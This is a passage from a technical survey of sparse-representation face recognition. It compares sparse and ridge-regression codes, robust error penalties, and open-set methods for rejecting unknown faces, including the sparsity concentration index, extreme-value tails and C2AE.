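Faces are alike, so when a classifier fits a new image with one person's photographs at a time, a wrong person's photographs can fit almost as well as the right person's. Zhang and colleagues fitted a photograph of person 32 in the Yale database with the photographs of person 32 and, separately, with those of person 5, who looks similar. Both fits were poor with fewer than three photographs and good with more than ten. The right person fit clearly better only between those numbers. Limiting the size of the coefficients therefore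 helps to tell the two people apart, and in this example limiting the ℓ2 norm worked as well as limiting the ℓ1 norm.

Most databases have the opposite problem, too few photographs of each person, and coding over everyone's photographs together can make up for this (see the section on recovery). Because everyone shares one code, a larger contribution from one person also leaves less for the others.

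To show that this does not require sparsity, Zhang and colleagues replaced the ℓ1 norm with ridge regression, which minimises

‖y − Ax‖₂² + λ‖x‖₂²

The solution is

x = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

The added λI makes the matrix invertible even when there are more photographs than pixels. As in the method of Shi and colleagues, the system can compute everything except y in advance. The class with the smallest regularised residual wins:

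rᵢ = ‖y − Aᵢxᵢ‖₂ / ‖xᵢ‖₂

Dividing the residual by the length of xᵢ favours a class that has large coefficients as well as a good fit. Suppose two people have one photograph each, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the new photograph is y = (1, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, ridge regression gives x = (0.72, 0.26), so person 2, the wrong person, has about a quarter of the weight. The ordinary residuals are 0.29 for person 1 and 0.80 for person 2, while the regularised residuals are 0.41 and 3.11. Both are smaller for person 1, but the margin is wider with the regularised residual. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the division improved accuracy only slightly.

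They also give a geometric account of coding over everyone, for the case without any penalty. Let ŷ be the reconstruction of y from all the photographs, vᵢ the part that comes from class i, and wᵢ the sum of all the other parts. Then

‖y − vᵢ‖₂² = ‖y − ŷ‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂² sin²(ŷ, vᵢ) / sin²(vᵢ, wᵢ)

where sin(a, b) is the sine of the angle between a and b. The residual is small if the class's own part points towards ŷ and if the other classes point elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues call this "double checking". By the law of sines, the last term is simply the squared length of wᵢ, what the other classes contribute, which also decides the winner in SRC. Nothing in the formula depends on x being sparse.

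In a gender classification test with two classes and 350 training photographs in each, coding each class separately with a penalty was more accurate than coding over both classes together. It gave 94.9 per cent with either norm, compared with 93.7 per cent for ridge regression over both classes and 92.3 per cent for SRC. Coding each class separately without a penalty gave 27.3 per cent, worse than guessing, because combinations of 350 photographs can reproduce almost any image reduced to 300 features.

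### How many features ridge regression needs

Zhang and colleagues compared ℓ1 and ridge codes on undamaged faces, using Eigenfaces as features. Their tests included 316 people from FRGC, a collection of less controlled photographs.

| Database | Features | ℓ1 on x | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale B | 50 | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Extended Yale B | 300 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| AR | 54 | 83.3% | 80.5% |
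| AR | 300 | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| FRGC | 100 | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| FRGC | 700 | 95.1% | 96.4% |

The ℓ1 penalty helps when there are few features and makes little difference when there are several hundred. Zhang and colleagues explain this by how well the features distinguish people. With good features, the photographs that match the input are mostly of the right person, so the code concentrates on them even without the penalty. With poor features, many people match about equally well, and the penalty helps choose among them.

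They checked this by computing codes with almost no penalty and comparing the distribution of the coefficients with a Gaussian curve and a Laplacian one, which has a sharper peak at zero. With 800 features from the Yale photographs, the Laplacian fitted far better, with a divergence (a measure of misfit) of 0.008 against 0.107 for the Gaussian. The evidence for the effect of fewer features is mixed. With 50 features, the Gaussian fitted the AR coefficients slightly better, at 0.023 against 0.026, but the Laplacian still fitted the Yale coefficients much better, at 0.015 against 0.082. The recognition rates support the explanation more clearly than these fits do.

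Ridge regression's speed advantage depends on which ℓ1 solver it is compared with. On the Multi-PIE database, ridge regression took 0.013 seconds per photograph, while an interior-point solver took 21 seconds, 1,600 times as long, for almost the same accuracy. The fastest ℓ1 solver, Homotopy, took 0.53 seconds but was two points less accurate. On the Yale data, an augmented Lagrangian solver matched the accuracy of ridge regression but took about 39 times as long. Even a roughly 40-fold difference matters to a system that searches a large database.

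### The reply to Shi and colleagues

Wright and colleagues replied in 2011 that the comparison was unfair because least squares had used all 19,800 pixels, while ℓ1 minimisation had used only 300 random mixtures of them. An ℓ1 solution of 300 equations has at most 300 nonzero entries, but sunglasses cover several thousand pixels, so no solver could have represented the damage in e. Least squares also fails with 300 features, because 300 equations don't determine 1,300 unknowns. SRC's inventors had used random features only for undamaged images. Wright and colleagues also objected that Shi and colleagues had chosen the training photographs at random, which put disguised faces in the dictionary.

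They therefore reran the comparison with equal numbers of pixels, using the same images and settings as the 2009 tests on the Yale database. With 60 per cent of the pixels replaced by random values, plain least squares recognised 59.4 per cent of the faces, least squares with the grey squares 59.9 per cent, and SRC 99.3 per cent. When an unrelated picture covered 30 per cent of the face, the rates were 87.4 per cent for plain least squares, 92.7 per cent with the grey squares and 98.5 per cent for SRC. At 50 per cent coverage, least squares with the grey squares recognised 66.2 per cent, slightly more than SRC's 65.3 per cent.

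On AR images of 80 × 60 pixels, SRC recognised 87 per cent of the faces with sunglasses, while plain least squares recognised 59.5 per cent. With scarves, plain least squares did better, recognising 85 per cent of the faces while SRC recognised 59.5 per cent.

Wright and colleagues then ran a test at the full 165 × 120 pixels, with five training photographs per person and eight kinds of test image. The table averages the results over similar kinds of image.

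| Test images | Number | SRC | Least squares | Least squares with squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or screaming | 200 | 94.0% | 78.5% | 77.0% |
| Sunglasses | 300 | 84.3% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Scarves | 300 | 66.3% | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| All | 800 | 80.0% | 68.5% | 77.75% |

SRC's lead in the last row comes entirely from the changes of expression. On the 600 disguised faces, least squares with the grey squares recognised 468 and SRC 452. Shi and colleagues designed the squares for sunglasses and scarves, so this result does not show that the method would handle other coverings. But a few atoms that roughly resemble the damage can compensate for the use of a squared error.

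The advantage of plain least squares on scarves also disappeared in this test, where its rate was 63.7 per cent instead of 85. The two tests differ in resolution, number of training photographs and facial expressions, and neither shows which of these mattered.

The reply defends the ℓ1 norm on e and shows that least squares tolerates much less random corruption than SRC. But the least-squares methods in the rerun differ from SRC in the penalties on both x and e. Testing whether x must be sparse requires changing only the norm on x.

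### Four combinations of norms

Wright and colleagues set out the four ways of combining ℓ1 and ℓ2, all subject to y = Ax + e.

| Norm on x | Norm on e | Suitable code | Suitable error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ1 | Few atoms | Gross errors in some pixels | SRC |
| ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Many small coefficients | Gross errors in some pixels | Robust ridge |
| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Few atoms | Small Gaussian noise in every pixel | Lasso |
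| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | Many small coefficients | Small Gaussian noise in every pixel | Ridge |

They advised choosing the combination whose assumptions match the problem, rather than the one that performs best on a particular database. If there are more photographs than pixels, some penalty on x is needed to make the solution unique, and the two norms can give quite different solutions. If there are more pixels than photographs, the choice of penalty matters less, and a penalty may not be needed at all.

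Zhang and colleagues tested ℓ2 on x with ℓ1 on e, here called robust ridge. Their solver resembles the augmented Lagrangian methods for SRC but computes x with precomputed matrices. They used the same Yale photographs as Wright and colleagues, so the results can be compared.

| Pixels corrupted | Least squares | Ridge | Robust ridge | SRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
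| 60% | 59.4% | 79.9% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 70% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| 80% | 15.9% | 13.2% | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 4.2% | 15.9% | 7.1% |

On these images, SRC owes its robustness to the ℓ1 penalty on e. Changing the norm on e from ℓ2 to ℓ1 raised the recognition rate from 79.9 to 100 per cent at 60 per cent corruption and doubled it at 70 per cent. Changing the norm on x from ℓ2 to ℓ1 did not improve the rate, and at 80 per cent corruption it lowered it by 13 points. Robust ridge also did better than SRC when a picture covered half of the face, at 82.3 per cent against 65.3 per cent, though it was slightly worse at 30 per cent coverage.

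This fits the theory in the section on recovery. In Wright and Ma's simulations, a penalty on x helped because fitting the corrupted pixels required large coefficients. The ℓ2 norm also penalises large coefficients, so it can prevent such fits without making the code sparse.

Sparsity helps, however, when the images have fewer pixels. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Multi-PIE test of the ℓ1 solvers with 1,743 training photographs of 40 × 30 pixels. With 70 per cent of the pixels corrupted, robust ridge recognised 68.4 per cent of the faces and the best ℓ1 solver, Homotopy, recognised 84.6 per cent. Each image then has 360 clean pixels, about one for every five photographs in the dictionary, compared with more than three for every photograph in the Yale test at the same level of corruption. Theory predicts an advantage for sparse codes at low resolution, and the critics' experiment confirms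 it.

Sunglasses and scarves separate the two penalties in another way. With eight training photographs per person at 83 × 60 pixels, the rates were:

| Method | Sunglasses | Scarves |
|---|---|---|
| SRC (ℓ1 on x, ℓ1 on e) | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| Robust ridge (ℓ2 on x, ℓ1 on e) | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Ridge (ℓ2 on x, ℓ2 on e) | 68.5% | 90.5% |

For sunglasses, only the norm on e affects the result. For scarves, replacing the ℓ1 norm on x accounts for most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the image still distinguishes people well because a scarf leaves the eyes visible, and that a sparse code then uses too few photographs to represent the covered face. They warn that the result may depend on the particular setting.

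A harder version of the experiment used seven training photographs per person from one session and 600 test images for each disguise. SRC recognised 69.8 per cent of the faces with sunglasses and 40.8 per cent of those with scarves, while robust ridge recognised 65.8 and 73.2 per cent. When histograms of local binary patterns, which record whether each neighbour of a pixel is brighter than it, replaced the pixel values, all three methods recognised between 92.5 and 95.8 per cent for both disguises. With these better features, the choice of norm made a difference of at most two points.

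### Comparisons beyond faces

Wu, Jarich and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Representation for Classification, Sparse or Non-sparse?*, compared an ℓ1 penalty on x with ridge regression in 13 settings, which included textures, leaves, food and the matching of people across surveillance cameras. Ridge regression was better in 11. Its largest gain was on a set of 61 textures, where it reached 93.3 per cent against 82.4 per cent for the sparse code. The sparse code did better on the two largest sets of images from an airport's cameras, with 77.9 per cent against 66.7 per cent on the larger one.

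They proposed a score for predicting which norm will do better:

score = (nearest-photograph accuracy ÷ accuracy of guessing) × d / n

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of training images. A high score means the features distinguish the classes well and are numerous relative to the images. For the Yale faces, the score is 24.8 × 504 / 1,207, or about 10.4. Ridge won in all 11 settings that scored above 5 and in neither of the two that scored below it. But Wu and colleagues chose the formula and the threshold after seeing these results, and they caution that the threshold may not carry over to other data. They also used the same λ for both penalties, though a given λ does not restrain squares and absolute values equally. Tuning each penalty separately might have changed some of the closer results.

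The two exceptions don't show that a large training set needs a sparse code. When Wu and colleagues condensed the training images into a smaller learned dictionary and kept the squared penalty, the rate on the largest camera set rose from 66.7 to 79.2 per cent, slightly above the rate for the sparse code over all the images.

*Sparseness helps* (Akhtar, Shafait and Mian, 2015) defends sparsity with a geometric argument. The class residual of Zhang and colleagues depends only on the ratio of two sines, and two classes can have the same ratio, in which case coding over all classes together cannot separate them. Akhtar and colleagues argue that the class that needs fewer atoms is then more likely to be right. Their argument shows that ties are possible, but not that they are common enough to matter. Sparse codes can also tie, as the six-pixel example with two damaged pixels showed.

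Their experiments are more useful. They computed a ridge code and a sparse code with at most 50 atoms, added the two, and chose the class with the largest sum of coefficients. On the AR database, with 20 random photographs of each person for training, this recognised 98.29 per cent of the faces. The ridge code alone reached 97.13 per cent and the sparse code alone 97.25 per cent, so the two are about equally good and make somewhat different mistakes. The method of Zhang and colleagues reached 97.65 per cent, which is about four fewer photographs than the combined code in a test set of 600, and SRC reached 96.51 per cent. On a harder collection of 101 kinds of object, the combined code reached 76.1 per cent, while SRC and ridge both reached 71.8 per cent.

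A third possibility is to forbid negative coefficients. *Sparse, Collaborative, or Nonnegative Representation* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2018) minimises ‖y − Ax‖₂² subject to x ≥ 0, with no other penalty. Without negative coefficients, photographs of the wrong people cannot cancel each other out, so the code is sparse even without an ℓ1 term. The constraint also suits faces under varying light, because each light source can only add brightness to an image. On AR faces with 54 features, the method's accuracy was 86.0 per cent, against 82.1 per cent for SRC and 80.3 per cent for ridge. With 300 features, it was only 0.3 points ahead of ridge.

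Three of these papers report the same AR test, with 300 Eigenfaces and seven training photographs per person, so their results help show how much small differences mean. SRC scored 93.3 per cent for Zhang and colleagues, 89.8 for Wu and colleagues and 90.3 for Xu and colleagues, while ridge scored 93.7, 91.9 and 93.7. SRC's results vary by more than three points with the implementation, which is more than its average distance from ridge. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the solver, SRC's score ranged from 68.2 to 93.3 per cent. Ridge has a closed-form solution and needs no iterative solver, so it avoids this source of error.

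When Xu and colleagues moved to photographs of birds, flowers, cars and everyday objects, the choice of features affected accuracy far more than the choice of norm. On 200 species of birds, SRC reached 7.7 per cent and ridge 9.4 per cent with hand-designed features, compared with 76.0 and 76.2 per cent with features from a deep neural network. Across all six collections, SRC and ridge differed by less than one point on the network's features, while the non-negative code was 0.8 to 3.2 points more accurate than the better of the two.

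The dispute showed that a classifier does not need sparse coefficients for undamaged images with informative features, since ridge regression reaches about the same accuracy with much less computation. Shi and colleagues were right about this, although their comparison on disguised faces did not test SRC properly. Wright and colleagues were right that corrupted pixels call for an ℓ1 penalty, or something stronger, on the error. Sparse coefficients remain useful when clean measurements are scarce, and they sometimes help slightly in other cases. For example, with the pixel weights of *Robust and Low-Rank Representation for Fast Face Identification with Occlusions*, a sparse x was slightly better overall than a ridge or non-negative one.

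Later researchers have continued to use both sparse and dense codes. *A sparsity augmented probabilistic collaborative representation based classification method* (2019) adds sparse codes to dense ones, and *Face recognition via compact second order image gradient orientations* (2022) describes ridge coding and its regularised residual alongside SRC.

Sparse codes can also be used as features, rather than to decide the class directly. Wong, Harandi and Sanderson (2013), in *On Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Encoding*, used them this way to decide whether two photographs show the same person when the system may have seen neither face before. SRC and ridge coding over labelled photographs do not extend naturally to that task, because both identify a face as one of the people in the dictionary. Wong and colleagues instead coded small patches of each face over a learned dictionary and averaged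 the codes within regions of the face, which made the result less sensitive to misalignment. Patch codes from ℓ1 minimisation gave higher recognition rates than those from a small neural network or a probabilistic model, but took considerably more computation.

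## Rejecting inputs that belong to no known class

SRC assigns every input to the class with the smallest residual, so at an office door it would identify a stranger as an employee. In open-set recognition, test inputs may come from classes absent from training, and the system should reject those inputs while still classifying the others. This requires a score that differs between inputs from known and unknown classes, and a threshold for that score.

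With one atom per pixel, every input fits exactly, so the reconstruction error is always zero. It therefore can't separate strangers from employees, even though a dictionary of employees alone should reproduce an employee better than a stranger. The evidence has to come from how the solution divides the input between x and e, and from how it divides x among the classes.

### Four signals

Four quantities can still vary from one input to another:

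- **The size of e**, measured by its ℓ1 norm or by its number of nonzero entries.
- **The total cost**, ‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁. The solver may always set x = 0 and e = y, so the cost never exceeds ‖y‖₁. Dividing by ‖y‖₁ gives a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the photographs are no help at all.
- **The smallest class residual**, computed after removing e.
- **The spread of the code**, meaning how the weight in x is distributed over the classes.

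The six-pixel dictionary from the section on random corruption shows how these can disagree. Its atoms are a₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). In the table, the first input is a damaged photograph of person 1, and the other three stand for strangers.

| Input | Code x | ‖e‖₁ | Cost ÷ ‖y‖₁ | Smallest residual | Largest share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 0) | (1, 0) | 6 | 0.70 | 0 | 100% |
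| (½, ½, 1, 1, ½, ½) | (½, ½) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The size of e ranks these inputs badly, because the known person has the largest error. The second input, an even blend of the two known people, has no error and the lowest cost, and only the residual and the spread of the code show that it matches neither person. The fourth input resembles nobody, and the solver uses no photographs for it. Removing e leaves nothing to reconstruct, so both class residuals are zero and a rule that accepts small residuals would accept this input. Only the cost clearly shows that something is wrong.

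All four signals fail on the third input. It could be a stranger who differs from person 1 at pixels 4 and 5, or person 1 with those two pixels damaged. Both cases give the same six numbers, so no score computed from the image can tell them apart.

The size of e has a similar problem in real photographs. If pixel brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random replacement differs from the true value by ⅓ on average. Replacing 60 per cent of the pixels therefore gives an average error of 0.2 per pixel, which is 40 per cent of the average brightness. SRC still identified nearly everyone at that level of corruption. A clean photograph of a stranger would probably leave a smaller error, because a mixture of other people's photographs can reproduce much of any face. A limit on e loose enough to accept the corrupted photographs would therefore let the stranger through.

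### The sparsity concentration index

In 2009 Wright and colleagues argued that the coefficients are better evidence than the residuals of whether an input belongs to a known class. They compared SRC with nearest-neighbour and nearest-subspace classifiers, which accept an input if its distance to the closest class is small enough. Each of those distances involves only one class, whereas SRC computes its coefficients over all the classes together, so they also show whether several classes explain the input about equally well.

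As an illustration, they shrank an unrelated image from the web to 12 × 10 pixels and coded it over 1,207 Yale photographs. Its coefficients spread across the whole dictionary, unlike those of the known person in the earlier test at that size.

Their sparsity concentration index (SCI) turns this difference into a number. For K classes, where xₖ is the part of the code that belongs to class k,

SCI(x) = (K · maxₖ ‖xₖ‖₁ / ‖x‖₁ − 1) / (K − 1)

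The ratio in the formula is the largest share of the total weight that any one class holds. It cannot fall below 1/K, so the rest of the formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1. With 38 classes, an even spread gives each class a share of 1/38 and an SCI of 0. If one class holds 60 per cent of the weight, the SCI is (38 × 0.6 − 1)/37, or about 0.59. If one class holds all of it, the SCI is 1. With only two classes, a 60 per cent share gives an SCI of 0.2, because an even split would give each class 50 per cent.

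The system rejects an input whose SCI falls below a chosen threshold. The block-voting method for scarves likewise discarded any block in which nobody held at least 26 per cent of the weight, which corresponds to an SCI of about 0.25 for the 100 people in that test.

A high SCI also makes the identification more reliable. As shown in the section on recovery, in a face dictionary with ν = 0.3 and no negative coefficients, a person with more than 65 per cent of the weight always has the smallest residual. With 38 people, this corresponds to an SCI of about 0.64. Above that value, the class with the most weight must also have the smallest residual.

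The SCI does not depend on the overall size of the code, so multiplying every coefficient by 0.01 leaves it unchanged. If the solver puts almost the whole input into e and a single coefficient of 0.01 on one photograph, the SCI is still 1, even though the photographs account for almost none of the input. Checking the objective value as well would catch this case, because that value would be close to ‖y‖₁.

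SCI also depends on the code being sparse. For the known person in the 12 × 10 example, the code with the smallest ℓ2 norm spread over many people, as a stranger's code would. *Recognition Via High-dimensional Data Classification* (Ma, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), a patent application by SRC's inventors, reports that the second-smallest class residual was about 8.6 times the smallest with the ℓ1 code, but only 1.3 times with the ℓ2 code. The experiments in the dispute over whether SRC needs sparse coefficients measured how often a method named the right class. Dense codes often did as well on that measure, but this does not show that they would be equally good at rejecting strangers.

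### Leaving half the people out

Ma and colleagues tested rejection on the Extended Yale B photographs, divided by lighting as in the corruption experiments. They put only half of the 38 people in the dictionary and tested on photographs of everyone. They also covered a random block of each test photograph with an unrelated image. Their score was the largest share of weight held by any one class, which ranks inputs in the same order as SCI when the number of classes is fixed.

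Each threshold gives a pair of rates, the share of known people accepted and the share of strangers accepted. Ma and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to 1 to trace a curve for each level of occlusion. A useless score gives a diagonal line, because it accepts both groups equally often.

| Share of face covered | Rejecting strangers by concentration | Naming known people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly perfect | 100% |
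| 30% | Nearly perfect | 98.5% |
| 50% | Clearly better than chance, but weaker | 65.3% |

The right-hand column comes from the earlier occlusion test, in which all 38 people were in the dictionary. Rejection and naming both weaken between 30 and 50 per cent coverage, as expected, because both depend on the same code. SRC uses photographs of other people to imitate the covering, and this also makes a known person's code look like a stranger's.

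At 50 per cent occlusion, concentration was the only one of the four scores tested that did significantly better than chance. The other three reduced the photographs to features, such as Eigenface coefficients, and measured the distance from the test photograph to the nearest training photograph. Covering part of a face changes many of those features, so these scores were weak baselines at high occlusion.

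The comparison also doesn't settle whether coefficients are better than residuals. It compares SRC's coefficients with other methods' distances, but SRC's own class residuals also come from the joint code. When the input is reproduced exactly, or e has been removed, a class with share s of the weight has a residual close to (1 − s) times the length of the whole reconstruction, provided that every photograph lies within ν of a common mean and no coefficient is negative. For ν = 0.3, the residual is within a factor of 1.86 of this value. Under these conditions, a small relative residual and a high SCI give almost the same information.

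The SCI and the winning class's residual can lead to different rejection decisions when the reconstruction is imperfect. In the least-squares version of SRC without an error vector, the misfit adds the same amount to every class's squared residual, so it never changes which class wins, but it does affect rejection based on the residual. Take an input of length 1 to which the losing classes contribute a part of length 0.1. The winner's residual is 0.1 if the fit is perfect, but about 0.51 if the dictionary misses a part of length 0.5. The SCI can be the same in both cases, because it depends only on how the weight is distributed. In SRC's robust version, the error vector e absorbs the missing part, so the residual doesn't reflect it either.

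### Fitting the tails of the residuals

Zhang and Patel (2017), in *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition*, returned to residuals, using a version of SRC without an error vector. They need to judge whether an input's smallest residual is unusually large for the class it seems to match. They call the residual of an input's own class the matched residual. Judging whether a residual is unusually large requires only the upper end of the distribution of matched residuals over known inputs, so they don't model the whole distribution.

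Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, provides a formula for this upper end. For many distributions, the amount z by which large values exceed a high cut-off u approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution, whose cumulative form is

G(z) = 1 − (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how far the tail stretches, and the shape ξ sets how slowly it decays. With σ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.2, for example, G is 0.81 for a residual that exceeds the cut-off by 0.1 and 0.98 for one that exceeds it by 0.3. Only about 2 per cent of known inputs whose residuals reach the tail would exceed the cut-off by more than 0.3. The formula makes residuals from different classes comparable, so a residual that is normal for a variable class can count as extreme for a uniform one.

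Zhang and Patel fit these tails without any examples of unknown classes:

1. Split the training images of each class at random, with 80 per cent serving as the dictionary and 20 per cent as test inputs.
2. Code the test inputs with SRC. Record the matched residual and the sum of the residuals of all the other classes.
3. Repeat with new random splits to collect many values.
4. For each class, fit one Pareto tail to the largest matched residuals and another to the smallest sums.

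The second tail covers small sums because the code of an input from no known class tends to spread across the classes. If the whole code falls on one class, the other classes reconstruct nothing, so each of their residuals is the full length of the input. If the code is spread, each of the other classes reconstructs a little and its residual is slightly smaller. Suppose there are ten classes, the input has length 1, and the parts reconstructed by the classes all point in the same direction. A fully concentrated code then gives a matched residual of 0 and a sum of 9 over the other classes, while an evenly spread code gives 0.9 and 8.1.

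In this idealised case the two numbers always add up to 9, so the sum gives no information beyond the matched residual. Real photographs differ from this case because the lighting varies and coefficients can be negative, so the sum may help in practice.

For a new input, the system takes the class with the smallest residual as its candidate. It computes a score S₁ from the matched tail and a score S₂ from the tail of the sums, each between 0 and 1, and combines them as S = S₁ + wS₂. If S exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the input as unknown. Otherwise it returns the candidate.

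### What the open-set tests found

On Extended Yale B, Zhang and Patel shrank the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, chose 10 of the 38 people at random as the known classes and trained on 80 per cent of their photographs. The test set combined the remaining 20 per cent with photographs of 10 to 28 of the other people. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used six digits as known classes and the other four as unknown. They repeated both experiments 50 times and plotted the averaged results as curves.

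They compared their method with four others: SCI, a rule based on the ratio of the two highest class scores, a plain threshold on the residual, and a support vector machine calibrated with extreme value theory. Their method did best on both collections. It also did best on two collections of object photographs, one with 10 known classes and up to 10 unknown ones, and the other with 20 known classes and 31 to 40 unknown ones.

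Zhang and Patel attribute SCI's weaker results to unknown inputs whose sparse codes resemble those of a known class. Such an input has a high SCI, so the system accepts it. For example, if 4 is a known class and 9 is not, a 9 with an angular top could draw most of its weight from images of 4. Residuals have the same weakness when the fit is nearly exact. Zhang and Patel's solver has to reproduce the input to within 0.001, and the six known digits have roughly 36,000 training images, while each image has only 784 pixels. A dictionary with even a tenth of those images could reproduce most inputs almost exactly. Part of the advantage on digits may therefore come from judging each class by its own tail, which a single SCI threshold cannot do.

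Ma and colleagues also tested SCI on the faces of people who were not in the dictionary, with nearly perfect results at moderate occlusion. Zhang and Patel therefore understate what SCI can do when they describe the SCI and ratio rules as designed to reject images that are not faces. But the people in that test were photographed in the same laboratory and with the same lamps as the people in the dictionary, and the strong results on Yale do not carry over to digits.

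Using the matched residuals without the sum of the others clearly reduced performance on Yale, and Zhang and Patel conclude that the two contain complementary information. This is surprising because the idealised calculation makes the sum redundant for faces. But the test included photographs under every lighting condition in the database, and these do not form as tight a bundle as the calculation assumes. The dictionary also had only about 510 photographs of 1,024 pixels each, so it could not reproduce most new images exactly, and part of each residual came from this poor fit.

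Accuracy is hard to interpret here because it depends on how many strangers are in the test. Each person has about 64 photographs, so the Yale test with 28 strangers contained roughly 1,780 photographs of strangers and 130 of known people. A system that rejected everybody would have an accuracy of 93 per cent in that test and 83 per cent in the test with 10 strangers. Zhang and Patel also report the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be zero for such a system because it recognises nobody. All the methods had very high F-measures on Yale, which Zhang and Patel attribute to the careful cropping and nearly identical backgrounds. As they added unknown classes, accuracy rose on Yale because the method was better at rejecting strangers than at naming known people, and fell on MNIST because it was worse at rejecting unknown digits than at naming known ones.

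### Thresholds set by hand

Zhang and Patel set the rejection threshold empirically for each collection. It was 0.006 × (1 + w) for the digits, 0.007 × (1 + w) for the Yale faces, and 0.05 × (1 + w) and 0.1 × (1 + w) for the two sets of objects. The largest coefficient is almost 17 times the smallest. They chose the tail size by cross-validation, and it ranged from 0.10 on Yale to 0.39 on one set of objects.

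The thresholds for faces and digits are also very low for a score that can reach 1. G is 0 where the tail begins and rises from there, so a threshold of about 0.008 rejects an input almost as soon as its residual enters the tail. Where the tail begins therefore matters much more than the shape of the fitted curve, which weakens the case for using the Pareto formula on those two collections.

The weight w depends on how many unknown classes the test contains. Zhang and Patel set it to a third of (1 − openness), where

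openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes))

The target classes are the ones to be identified. For Yale with 10 known people and 28 strangers, this gives 1 − √(20/48), or about 0.35, and a weight of 0.22. With only 10 strangers, the weight is 0.27. The adjustment is small, but it requires the number of unknown classes, which is known in an experiment but not in practice, where, for example, any number of strangers may walk past a camera at an office door.

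The method also has the usual requirements of SRC, and it needs enough images of each class to split them repeatedly and fit two distribution tails. Zhang and Patel leave the case of one or a few images per class as an open problem.

### What the error vector absorbs, a detector cannot flag

The robust version of SRC works because its error vector e can absorb almost anything. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, e absorbed a picture of a baboon that covered part of a face, as well as the shadow under the nose, which does not fit the linear model. In another, it absorbed a pair of sunglasses and small misalignments at the edges of the face. A stranger's face differs from known faces in similar places, such as the eyebrows, nostrils and corners of the mouth. The error vector can absorb those differences too, and the rest of the photograph may then look like a known person.

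Suppose a method names every known person correctly even when any d pixels of that person's photograph are changed arbitrarily. It must then accept every image that differs from a known person's photograph in at most d pixels. If a stranger's photograph is that close, the method gives the stranger the known person's name. No choice of score or threshold can prevent this without also rejecting some damaged photograph of the known person. The third input in the six-pixel table is an example with d = 2.

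Random corruption causes less trouble because it rarely resembles the difference between two people. In principle, a detector could examine the pattern of the error vector e as well as its size. Scattered errors of either sign suggest a faulty sensor, while errors along the outlines of the features suggest a different face or a misaligned one. A block of errors is ambiguous, because a scarf produces one and a stranger's beard might too. SRC ignores pixel positions, so its scores do not depend on how the errors are arranged.

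A related problem in open-set recognition is open space risk, which *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes as the proportion of the region assigned to a class that lies far from the class's training data. The survey presents open-set recognition as a compromise between this risk and ordinary errors on the training data. Making a classifier robust to gross corruption deliberately gives each class a large open space. In the six-pixel example, raising pixel 5 of a₁ from 0 to 6,000 leaves the code at (1, 0), so the SCI is 1 for an input thousands of units away from every training image. The same behaviour makes SRC useful on damaged photographs.

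The conflict is sharper for methods that tolerate more damage. The logistic weights of regularized robust coding treat a pixel that differs slightly too much from a known face almost the same as one that differs enormously, so the evidence against a stranger reduces to the number of pixels the method discards. The Markov random field method could identify most faces from about 1,600 clean pixels, but a rule loose enough to accept those matches would also accept a stranger who matched some known person on a similar number of pixels. That method also fits each person separately, so it produces no shared code whose concentration could reveal a stranger.

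Alignment can also make it harder to detect a stranger, someone who isn't in the dictionary. It searches for the shift and rotation that minimise ‖e‖₁, which helps a known face match its own photographs. But the search runs for every person in the dictionary, so it also finds the position in which a stranger looks most like each of them.

A system can recover some ability to detect strangers by modeling fewer kinds of corruption. If it has atoms for sunglasses and scarves instead of one for every pixel, it cannot reproduce every input, so a large reconstruction error is again evidence that the face belongs to no known person. However, it will also reject an enrolled person with a bandaged cheek, because none of its atoms match the bandage. The designer has to decide which kinds of corruption to expect, since a covering that the system treats as normal can no longer be evidence that the wearer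 is a stranger.

### Reconstruction errors in a neural network

Standard neural network classifiers have the same difficulty with unknown classes, because they assign each input to one of the classes they learned. *C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) applies the comparison of matched and non-matched residuals to a neural network. Its decoder tries to rebuild the input once for each class, as SRC does with each class's coefficients.

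Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder learns to extract features from images, and a classifier learns to predict the class from those features. In the second, the encoder stays fixed and a decoder learns to produce an image from the features and a class label. Training pushes the decoder towards the original image when the label is correct and towards an unrelated image from another class when it is wrong, so that wrong labels give poor reconstructions. Wrong labels stand in for unknown classes because the network has no examples of those.

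At test time, the decoder tries to reconstruct the input with every known label, and the system keeps the smallest reconstruction error, measured by the ℓ1 norm. This error should be small for inputs from known classes and larger for inputs from unknown classes. If it is below a threshold, the system accepts the classifier's predicted class.

Oza and Patel also replaced the hand-set threshold with a calculation. They fit one Pareto tail to the largest errors under correct labels and another to the smallest errors under wrong labels. They then choose the threshold τ that minimises

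(1 − p) · P(matched error > τ) + p · P(non-matched error < τ)

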